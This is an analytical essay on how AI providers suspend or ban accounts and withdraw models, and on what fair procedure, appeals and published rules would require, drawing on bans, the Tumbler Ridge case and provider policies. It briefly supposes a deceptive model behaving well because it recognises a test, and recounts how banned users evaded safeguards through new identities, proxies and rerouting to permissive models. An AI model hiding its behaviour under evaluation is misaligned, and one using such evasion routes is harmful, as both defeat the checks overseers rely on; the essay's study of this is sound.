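# Due process, appeals and transparency when AI providers cut off access

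## What a cutoff is, and what fair procedure would ask of it

Most people use AI models as a hosted service. A company, called the provider, runs the model on computers it owns or rents and controls who may use it. Users send requests over the internet through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that connects the model to other software. They don't have a copy of the model, and every request goes to the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse requests at any time. A cutoff is any decision that ends or suspends access to a model, whether for one account, an organisation, a group of people or everyone.

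Providers also have milder measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists what users may not do in its *Usage Policy*. Under the policy, Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the user's access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar range of measures for ChatGPT and the company's other products. OpenAI weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing among them. A suspension lasts until a review or a set date, while a ban closes a single account indefinitely.

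Cutoffs vary widely in how many people they affect. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. A provider can also close a whole organisation's access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. About 60 employees lost a tool they relied on for their daily work. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), reported that access came back after 15 hours and that the apparent cause was a false positive, in which a provider treats an innocent account as a violator. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban, and Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) relayed complaints from people who said they lost access after an identity check with Russian documents.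 The widest cutoff is a model withdrawal, which removes a model from all its users at once. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026 after a government order, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised that order.

### The ladder of restrictions

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early overview of these measures in *Deployment Corrections*. Drawing on incident response in cybersecurity, they described five groups of measures that a developer should be able to take when a model already on the market turns out to be dangerous.

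| Restriction | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| On users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| On capability | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, withdraw the option to retrain it for a special task, limit its autonomy |
| On use | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and using other tools |
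| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

O'Brien and colleagues call this a toolbox and expect developers to combine the tools. They list the tools roughly from narrow reach to wide, which can mislead because a blocked user loses the whole service, while a cap on prompts slightly limits everyone. They include an independent reviewer only in the moratorium on bringing back a withdrawn model, and list no comparable step for a blocked user.

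*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presented the same options as a spectrum and added that developers need thresholds for using them, along with continuous logging and monitoring. All of this depends on the model being hosted. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable.

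### The safety case

Misuse of a hosted model happens on the provider's own machines, so the provider can stop it while it is going on, which few suppliers of dangerous goods can do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is behind it and bans the accounts involved. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. This is a company's account of its own successes, and a banned group may open new accounts or move to another model. Even so, an attacker who depends on the model loses it for a while, and requiring a procedure to finish before the ban would let the attacker keep using the model in the meantime.

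A provider may also need to correct its own mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests before release will not catch everything. Testing methods are immature, some dangers appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems, and a deceptive model might behave well because it has recognised the test. A model can also become more capable after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

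In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that an opposition movement is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and notifies customers by email and through the API portal. In a second scenario, attackers break through a model's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the company withdraws the model altogether. It considers exempting approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could take over those customers' accounts.

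O'Brien and colleagues compare such shutdowns to the emergency stops in nuclear plants, financial markets and lifts. They would have some restrictions trigger automatically where failure is fast, and let people decide on those that need careful thought. This division matters for fair procedure because it suggests that only some restrictions need to be imposed quickly.

### Why the power needs a check

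O'Brien and colleagues recognized that users come to depend on a model once it is available, and that a shutdown can break the applications they have built on it, with severe economic harm or even loss of life in some industries. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, and these early withdrawals did little damage of this sort because no one had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected the dependence to deepen as adoption spread, and Belo's 15-hour cutoff in 2026 supports that expectation on a small scale.

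Few companies hold the power to cut off access to AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the models on which other firms build products. They cite an estimate that payments for access to these models passed $37 billion in 2025, triple the previous year's figure. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a startup programme, had built their business on AI from the start, and nearly all of those relied on at least one of these three providers.

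These providers also compete with their customers. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup with a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. Nobody had accused Windsurf of misuse. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a rule against unjust discrimination, like the rules that once bound railways and telegraph companies. A provider could answer that businesses normally choose their customers, and that a customer can keep a second supplier or run an open model on its own machines. Tom's Hardware reported that many readers gave Belo that advice, but noted that running a model oneself takes infrastructure and that Claude seemed well ahead of the alternatives for programming. Fair procedure would demand less of a provider than a duty to serve. The provider could still set its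 own rules, but would find it harder to pass off a commercial motive as a safety decision.

Governments have also begun to take an interest. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that standards for access to the most advanced models are fragmented and that companies set them ad hoc. It calls for shared and more accountable processes.

### What makes power arbitrary

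On the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out, people are free to the extent that no one has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The opposite condition is domination. The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave suffers little interference, and may suffer less as he learns to read the master's moods, but he is no freer, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. By the same reasoning, a provider that hardly ever bans innocent users can still hold arbitrary power over them if its good intentions are users' only protection.

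Arbitrary power here means uncontrolled power. It need not be random, since a slave may predict his master perfectly well. Nor is all discretionary power arbitrary, since a central bank has wide discretion but answers for how it uses it. Some philosophers hold that power is not arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Others, including Pettit, require control by the affected people themselves. The procedural version fits cutoffs more easily because users do not elect their provider. On this version, a provider uses its power arbitrarily when it acts at will and no rule, reason or reviewer can constrain it. A harsh rule that the provider applies faithfully would pass this test, though it might be open to other objections. A promise of review would not be enough if the provider could drop it whenever it became inconvenient, because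 the constraint has to hold when circumstances change.

Critics reply that non-domination is an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, only the chance of a wrongful ban matters, and a provider owes its users little more than sufficient accuracy. Pettit answers that it matters whether a low chance of interference comes from a master's benevolence or from limits on the master's power. Even someone who cares only about error rates has a reason to want fair procedure for cutoffs, because outsiders can hardly judge a provider's accuracy unless someone can contest its decisions.

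The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that domination comes in degrees and that private parties can dominate as well as states. Its examples include warehouse and delivery workers whose hours and jobs depend on an algorithm, typically with no way to contest its decisions. A user who loses an account because an automated classifier labeled their activity a likely violation may be in a similar position. Losing a chatbot is far from slavery, and how much it matters depends on how much the user relies on the service. A company that would have to stop work has a stronger claim than a hobbyist with a free account.

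### The parts of due process

Due process is the legal term for fair procedure before, or soon after, a serious loss. According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, its purpose in American law is to protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses, and its core is notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. It does not forbid the loss itself, so a provider that follows it can still ban people.

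Due process for a cutoff has six parts. The provider publishes its rules in advance, so that users can stay within them. It gives notice that access has ended or is about to end. It gives reasons, which means the rule and the conduct that broke it. The user then gets a chance to answer, and someone impartial decides, preferably a person with no stake in defending the original decision. Finally, somebody with the power to restore access can review the result. The parts depend on one another, since an appeal is largely guesswork if the user doesn't know the reasons for the cutoff. Belo could appeal through an online form, but its technology chief said the firm had no idea which policy it had breached (NDTV, *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO*).

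Courts and agencies sometimes go much further. A well-known 1975 list of procedural rights by the American judge Henry Friendly, reproduced by Ballotpedia, includes calling witnesses, cross-examining hostile ones and having a lawyer. No provider could offer all that to millions of banned accounts, many of them presumably spam or fraud. But due process has always varied with the stakes, and a short explanation and a second look by a person require far less than a trial.

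### Why the constitution seldom helps

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the states to take life, liberty or property without due process. It does not restrict purely private conduct, a limit that lawyers call the state action doctrine (Open Casebook, *The State Action Doctrine*). *State Action Doctrine* attributes this limit to the view that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, which can then regulate private parties by ordinary statute.

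A private company can count as a state actor in rare cases. Willamette Law Online's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) summarises a US Supreme Court case that somewhat resembles a cutoff. A private non-profit that ran New York's public access television channels suspended people over the content of a film they had submitted. They sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The majority held that a private body becomes a state actor when it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to the state alone, and that running public access channels is not such a function. Running an AI model is even less likely to qualify. A banned user who sued a provider under the Constitution would therefore very probably lose because the provider is not a state actor, unless the government was involved in the ban.

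California, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, has a partial exception in its judge-made law. In the California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co* (2000), an insurer had dropped an obstetrician from its lists of preferred doctors under a contract that let either side leave without cause. The insurer revealed only when pressed that the reason was his history of malpractice suits, all older than the contract. The court held that a duty of fair procedure can override such a clause, but only where the insurer is so powerful that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the same court required private universities to give accused students notice and a meaningful chance to be heard, but declined to require live hearings or cross-examination. Whether the doctrine reaches an AI provider would depend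 on how badly exclusion hurts someone's livelihood. A programmer would struggle to meet the test if they could switch to a rival model the next morning, but might have a case if several dominant providers had shut them out.

Most users therefore have to rely on other protections. Some are procedures that providers offer voluntarily. Others are contractual, since documents such as Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are binding agreements, though the provider drafts them. The rest are statutory, mainly in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to explain their decisions and handle complaints.

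### The Santa Clara Principles

Social media companies faced the same complaints years before AI providers did. The best-known voluntary code from that period is *The Santa Clara Principles*, which human rights groups, advocates and academics launched in 2018. Access Now, ARTICLE 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and eleven other organisations wrote a fuller version in 2020 and 2021. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed the Principles. The Principles were not intended as a template for regulation.

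The code covers account suspensions as well as deleted posts, and groups its practical demands under numbers, notice and appeal. Companies should publish how many accounts they suspend, how many users appeal and how many succeed. A notice should identify the content, the specific clause it broke and how the company detected it, and the user should still be able to open the notice after losing the account. A person who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, consider new information and explain the result. Companies should use automated suspension only where they have high confidence in its accuracy. The code treats independent review as a long-term possibility.

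Much of this applies easily to AI providers, but notice is harder. The Principles allow exceptions to notice for spam, phishing and malware if the company announces those exceptions in its rules. These are special cases on a social network, but AI providers have cutoffs in large part to stop people who use models to write malware or run frauds. Telling these people how they were caught would help them avoid detection next time. Other parts of due process carry less risk, since a provider can publish its rules long before any cutoff and hear an appeal after access has ended. Which of these parts can providers add without slowing their safety work or revealing how it operates?

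## How accounts are flagged and cut off, and how mistakes arise

Whether fair procedure would slow a provider down depends on how the provider finds violators and who decides what happens to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have described this process in documents that vary widely in detail. It begins with a signal of possible misuse, moves to some form of review, and ends in a sanction and occasionally a report to the authorities.

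### Signals

Most monitoring begins with what users type. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to spot a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once while the user talks to the main model. Together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or disrupting harmless conversations. OpenAI combines classifiers with reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

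Misuse is often hard to detect from a single message, so Anthropic also uses software that summarises each interaction and analyses the summaries together. This can expose an automated propaganda campaign, for example, even if every post in it looks ordinary. Anthropic's investigators also compare accounts with typical usage and look for sudden spikes in activity.

For images, providers start with hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. This finds only images already catalogued. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company also uses a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn to catch new ones. Anthropic described only hash matching in the first half of 2025, when it reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children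 (NCMEC), but it has since added classifiers. A match with a catalogued image is strong evidence, while a classifier's verdict on a new image is less certain. OpenAI said in its DSA report for 2024 that it temporarily removes images the classifier flags and has a human moderator review them.

Other signals concern the account itself. OpenAI lists improperly shared API keys, signs that a stranger has taken over the account, and failure to complete an identity or age check. Customers in Italy get 60 days to complete the age check before OpenAI disables the account. Anthropic blocks some countries entirely and has described the traces people leave when they get around the block. These include virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, as well as foreign phone numbers, disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and logins through proxy servers that an earlier group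 of banned accounts had used. Plenty of honest people use a VPN or a disposable email address, so any one of these signals alone is weak evidence of evasion.

Some leads come from users or from other providers. Users can report a shared chat to OpenAI, and OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that both automated systems and trained experts review such reports. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* invites business customers to help narrow down violations by attaching a scrambled ID for each of their users to the requests they send. The IDs are optional, but without them Anthropic has less information to distinguish one bad user from the firm that serves them.

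### Who decides

OpenAI says that trained staff assess each account or conversation flagged for suspected violence, considering context such as the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to end access immediately and may also close the user's other accounts. On its general moderation page, updated six days later, OpenAI says only that its team "may" review flagged content.

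OpenAI disclosed in its DSA report for 2024 that an automated system records each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. The individual violations "typically" come from manual review, and a person reads any appeal.

Anthropic has disclosed less about which decisions are automated and which are made by people. It refers to "a combination of automated systems and human review", and the overview to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions account-level actions without saying who takes them. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a process in which rules and thresholds triggered automated actions, while people audited the systems and decided edge cases. If Anthropic still works this way, an ordinary ban may go through without anyone reading the conversation. The number of bans also suggests this.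 The 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day, and spending five minutes checking each one would occupy more than 650 people for eight hours every day of the week.

Most flags don't need to end in a ban. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans only "in a very limited set of circumstances" for egregious behaviour. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, repeat violators may also get more sensitive filters until they have gone a period with few or no violations. Because a block takes effect within the conversation, a provider can often stop the harmful answer first and decide about the account later.

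OpenAI reports every instance of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC and immediately bans the account. If the offender is using another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. OpenAI bans the developer only if a pattern of abuse persists.

### Why a good detector still flags many innocent people

Anthropic acknowledges that its systems produce false positives and also miss some violators. The error rate is harder to establish. In the part of its DSA report on accuracy and possible error, OpenAI stated that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but the share of its flags that are wrong can't be calculated from that figure. Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, but these numbers don't give an error rate either, because they leave out users who never appealed.

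An example with invented numbers shows why the rate matters. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, violate its rules. Its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. It therefore flags 45,000 violators and 19,900 of the 9,950,000 innocent accounts. About 31% of the 64,900 flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 1 in 500 innocent accounts.

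The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of accounts that really do violate the rules. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of violators that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then:

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The next table keeps the same invented detector and the same 10 million accounts, and changes only the base rate.

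| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450,000 | 19,000 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 45,000 | 19,900 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 4,500 | 19,990 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 20,000 | 99.6% |

The number of wrongful flags hardly moves, because almost everyone is innocent in every row. The number of correct flags collapses.

A sweep for spam or fake accounts is more like the 5% case. Violators are common and tend to sign up in batches with similar details. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose operators relied on home internet proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. A provider that searches only among accounts fitting such a pattern raises the base rate before its detector runs, so it can ban automatically with a fairly low share of errors. In a very large sweep, though,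 a 4% share of errors still affects many people.

Looking for someone who is planning a killing is more like the 0.001% case, with 100 dangerous people among 10 million. For nine in ten flags to be right, the detector could flag only about one innocent account in a million, a rate 2,000 times lower than that of the detector in the example. If a provider banned people based only on the example detector's flags, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent.

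Human review helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose that reviewers judge 95% of both guilty and innocent users correctly. At a base rate of 0.5%, they would cut wrongful bans from 19,900 to 995, about 2% of all bans, but would also clear 2,250 violators. At 0.001%, they would still ban about 1,000 innocent people to stop some 86 dangerous ones. Rare threats therefore need a further, slower review, and OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for the limited number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm. The example also overstates the benefit of review by assuming that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A violent scene from a novel that fools a classifier might also fool a person who sees only part of the draft.

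Some mistakes have little to do with this kind of accuracy. When a thief uses a stolen API key, the evidence appears on the owner's account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that looked only at the content of those requests would blame the victim of the theft. OpenAI treats a suspected takeover as a security restriction, separate from its temporary safety suspensions, so the owner isn't accused of misuse.

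Links between accounts can also mislead. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were building software for armed drone swarms. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Closing all of a team's accounts makes sense, since the team could otherwise continue from another account. But a colleague who had nothing to do with the drones, or a stranger who used the same proxy, might look much the same to the provider.

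### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, then killed herself, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should refer the case to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account. It did not refer the case because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

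OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary's letter leaves out what the attacker wrote on either account and when she opened the second, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the reviewers made a reasonable call in June 2025 or overlooked something obvious.

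The letter followed a meeting with Canadian ministers, and Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported that politicians had summoned the company's leaders. By then OpenAI had loosened its test for telling the police. The earlier wording, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, required "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Under the newer criteria, a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company found it today.

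O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, keep revising its referral criteria with the government and experts, and direct distressed users to local help. The company would get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

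The ban closed one account, but it did not restrain the attacker, alert anyone who could, or keep her off ChatGPT. Once a provider closes an account, it can also no longer watch that account for warning signs. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

Referring a user to the police is a separate decision from banning them because it needs different evidence. A provider can tell from the conversation whether the user broke a rule, but to decide on a referral it has to predict what they will do outside the chat. Mistaken referrals are also harder to correct, because an appeal can restore an account but can't undo a police visit. A lower threshold for referral would catch more real threats, but because such threats are rare, it would also send the police to many more harmless people. Reporting child abuse images doesn't require predicting what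 the user will do, because possessing them is itself a crime.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent body of experts to decide difficult cases. The article concedes that such a duty might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, because a credible threat of imminent harm was not necessarily clear. For cases like this, the expert body seems more useful than the reporting duty, though it would have to work quickly and read private conversations.

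British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation into what the company did. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

### Bans that worked as intended

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes many bans that, the company says, hit their intended targets. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and cautions that they are not typical misuse, so they are poor evidence of how accurate its millions of routine bans are.

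The influence operations are the clearest cases, since several users described their own deception. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which invented batches of news stories for rural viewers. That person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The users of three accounts worked for Iranian state propaganda bodies and hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but then named their institutions and roles in conversation. Anthropic also banned the accounts behind four operations that supplied Russian state media, after matching some of Claude's output to published items.

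A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic judged that the campaign had reached no real audience. The user also wrote promotional posts for shops, and lost that work too when Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it.

Suspected biological misuse required harder judgements. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts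 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developer also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

In the other cases, much depended on earlier safeguards. A researcher who planned bird flu experiments with Claude for several weeks had to use Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help. Another account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifier allowed it because the proposal aimed to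 weaken the virus. The classifier also did little to stop two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and institutions partly to protect them. Withholding these details also prevents outsiders from checking its evidence. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide whether their work was meant for medicine or weapons. A provider can usually tell where someone is connecting from faster than it can tell what they intend. But a rule about location also applies to people whose work raises no concern. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian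 science.

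## Published rules, and whether cutoffs follow them

When Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers, it could rely on a published rule about location. Outsiders can check whether a provider follows a rule like that, but how useful the check is depends on how firmly the provider has committed to following the rule.

### What providers forbid and what they reserve

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules for users, as the DSA requires of the services it covers. Anthropic's current Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Its prohibitions fall under 15 headings and range from designing biological weapons and breaking into computer networks to plagiarism and erotic chat. In another 11 areas, including medicine, credit and housing, Anthropic allows people to use Claude but generally requires a qualified person to review its recommendations before anyone relies on them. Some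 prohibitions are precise. For example, security researchers may look for weaknesses in a system they own or have permission to test. Others are very broad, such as the ban on spreading "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues", which could cover a student's muddled essay about vaccines.

OpenAI gives five groups of reasons for closing an account: common usage violations, breaches of its terms, suspected account takeovers, repeated violations after a warning, and failure to verify identity. The list of usage violations includes the catch-all "Other inappropriate or illegal content". Google has a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy as well as general terms of service. Users banned from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, quoted the notice they received in *About: This service has been disabled in this account*, a thread on the company's developer forum.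 The notice mentioned a "violation of Terms of Service" without naming a clause.

Users can learn much less about which sanction to expect. Anthropic attaches the same range of measures, from a warning to termination, to all 15 headings, so a user can't tell from the policy whether plagiarism would bring a warning or a ban. The policy specifies a consequence only for child sexual abuse and exploitation, which Anthropic reports to the authorities. OpenAI gives warnings for "certain policy violations" and sets a deadline to fix the problem, but its page on account closures doesn't list which violations qualify. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, points to one Anthropic help page with the sentence "We will provide a warning before suspension". That page deals with reports of illegal content, and elsewhere Anthropic says only that it may warn users, so someone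 who saw that sentence first could easily expect a warning they hadn't been promised.

Anthropic has loosened its wording on evidence. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the company could act "if we discover" that someone's product or usage violated its policies. Another earlier version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, used the words "if we learn that you have violated". The current clause begins "If we suspect that you may have violated". Anthropic may simply be describing its practice more candidly, since a company that acts on classifier flags is often acting on suspicion. Still, the change weakens the position of someone whom Anthropic has wrongly banned. Under the 2023 wording, they could object that there had been no violation to discover, but Anthropic can now reply that it only needed to suspect one.

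The same suspicion is enough for a warning and for a permanent ban. In the invented example of a detector whose flags were wrong 31% of the time, every flag, including the wrong ones, would arguably justify closing the account. Anthropic does usefully specify that running into a block on Claude's output does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI writes that bans "occur when there are violations" and gives no standard of proof on that page. It openly accepts weaker evidence for temporary suspensions after a suspected takeover, which is reasonable because such a suspension protects the account's owner and ends once the owner regains control.

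Anthropic's October 2025 Consumer Terms give the company even more freedom. It may suspend or terminate access "at any time without notice to you" if it believes that a user has breached the terms. It may also end a paid subscription "at any time for any other reason". Users may not do anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including harm to its reputation. Anthropic can revise the terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using the service accepts the revision. It may also agree on different usage restrictions with certain government customers, and outsiders may never see those restrictions.

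The official reason for a cutoff can still affect how much money a user loses. Anthropic gives no refund if it ends a subscription because of a violation. If it ends the subscription for another reason, it refunds the unused part to customers who bought through its website. Anthropic therefore gains financially when it classifies a cutoff as a violation, though the sums are small for most individuals. It also limits its total liability to the greater of six months of the user's fees and $100.

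Clauses like these permit almost any cutoff of a consumer account, so knowing that a particular cutoff was within the contract tells an outsider very little. A more useful test is whether a published rule about conduct or eligibility covers the facts. If no such rule does, the provider has relied on its power to act at will, and that kind of power counts as arbitrary.

### Does publishing the criteria help violators?

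Providers have a plausible reason to keep their rules vague. If they publish exactly what gets an account banned, violators can stay just within the rules. Honest users seldom come close to breaking them and would gain little from more exact wording. Violators do adapt, as the developer of the covert platform for life scientists did by sending biology questions to other models. But that developer could tell what was off limits without reading any policy, because Anthropic's classifiers had been blocking such questions.

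The objection treats four kinds of information as if they were one.

| What the provider discloses | What an evader gains | What an honest user gains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule: which conduct or customers it excludes | Little, unless the rule depends on a number or a formality | Can comply, and can contest a ban that no rule covers |
| The ladder of sanctions | Can plan to use up the warnings | Knows whether a first mistake could cost the account |
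| The standard of proof: how sure the provider must be | Almost nothing | Knows what an appeal has to show |
| The detection signals | A list of things to change | Can explain an innocent VPN or a borrowed payment card |

People who run serious abuse usually know that they are breaking the rules. The user in Bangladesh who wrote that nobody knew the news was fake did not need a usage policy to recognise the deception. Anthropic seems to think that detailed rules do more good than harm. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered scattered prohibitions on influence operations into one section and added examples from the misuse it had seen that year. The section now covers fake accounts, networks of supposedly independent news sites, and attempts to plant misleading material where AI systems will find it. Propagandists gain little from reading this list, because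 to comply they would have to give up their fake accounts and sites.

Rules that depend on a number are easier to exploit. If a provider excludes companies that are more than 50% owned from a certain country, an owner there can sell shares until it holds 49% and keep control in some other way. To prevent this, the provider can add a broader test of who controls the company. The ownership threshold then settles most cases, and the broader test catches companies that restructure to avoid it.

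Knowing the sequence of penalties helps evaders somewhat. Someone who knows that a first violation brings only a warning can open 20 accounts and commit one violation on each. A provider can prevent this by announcing that it gives no warnings for grave violations or to people who run multiple accounts. For minor violations, the drawback is tolerable because a user who deliberately uses up a warning on a few erotic chats gains little.

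The standard of proof is the safest of the four to publish. A provider could announce that it will restrict an account briefly on suspicion, ban it only when a violation is more likely than not, and close a whole company's access only when it is highly confident of a violation. An attacker could hardly exploit this without knowing what evidence the provider has or how the provider weighs it. The score at which a classifier raises a flag, however, belongs with the detection signals, because an attacker could try to stay under it. Providers have another reason to be reluctant to publish the standard of proof, since users and courts could hold them to it.

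The objection is strong for detection signals. If a provider revealed which proxy networks it recognises, or how many accounts may share a payment card before it investigates, organised groups would adjust within hours. But a provider can reveal the general kind of signal without the details. Anthropic has already named VPNs, virtual cards and disposable email addresses in its threat report. If it told a banned user that the problem was location, an honest traveller could send proof of residence. An evader would also learn what they had failed to hide, which is a real drawback, and a provider might reasonably withhold even that from a suspected criminal group. The need to protect signals does not justify a vague rule or an unstated standard of proof.

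Secrecy is even harder to defend when a provider ends access for reasons other than dangerous use. Anthropic and Google have ended access over commercial disputes, third-party software and corporate ownership. Anthropic has also recently added a rule about how people treat its model.

### Cruelty towards Claude

Since November 2026, Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the company is highly uncertain whether models like Claude have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The rule is therefore a precaution to protect the models, while most of the policy protects people.

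Anthropic told users that it would apply the rule only in "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and research on the model remain allowed. These limits are sensible, but they appear only in Anthropic's announcement. In the policy itself, the rule is a single line among prohibitions on self-harm content and harassment. Someone who reads only the policy must guess whether the rule's word "needless" covers a horror writer who torments a character played by Claude.

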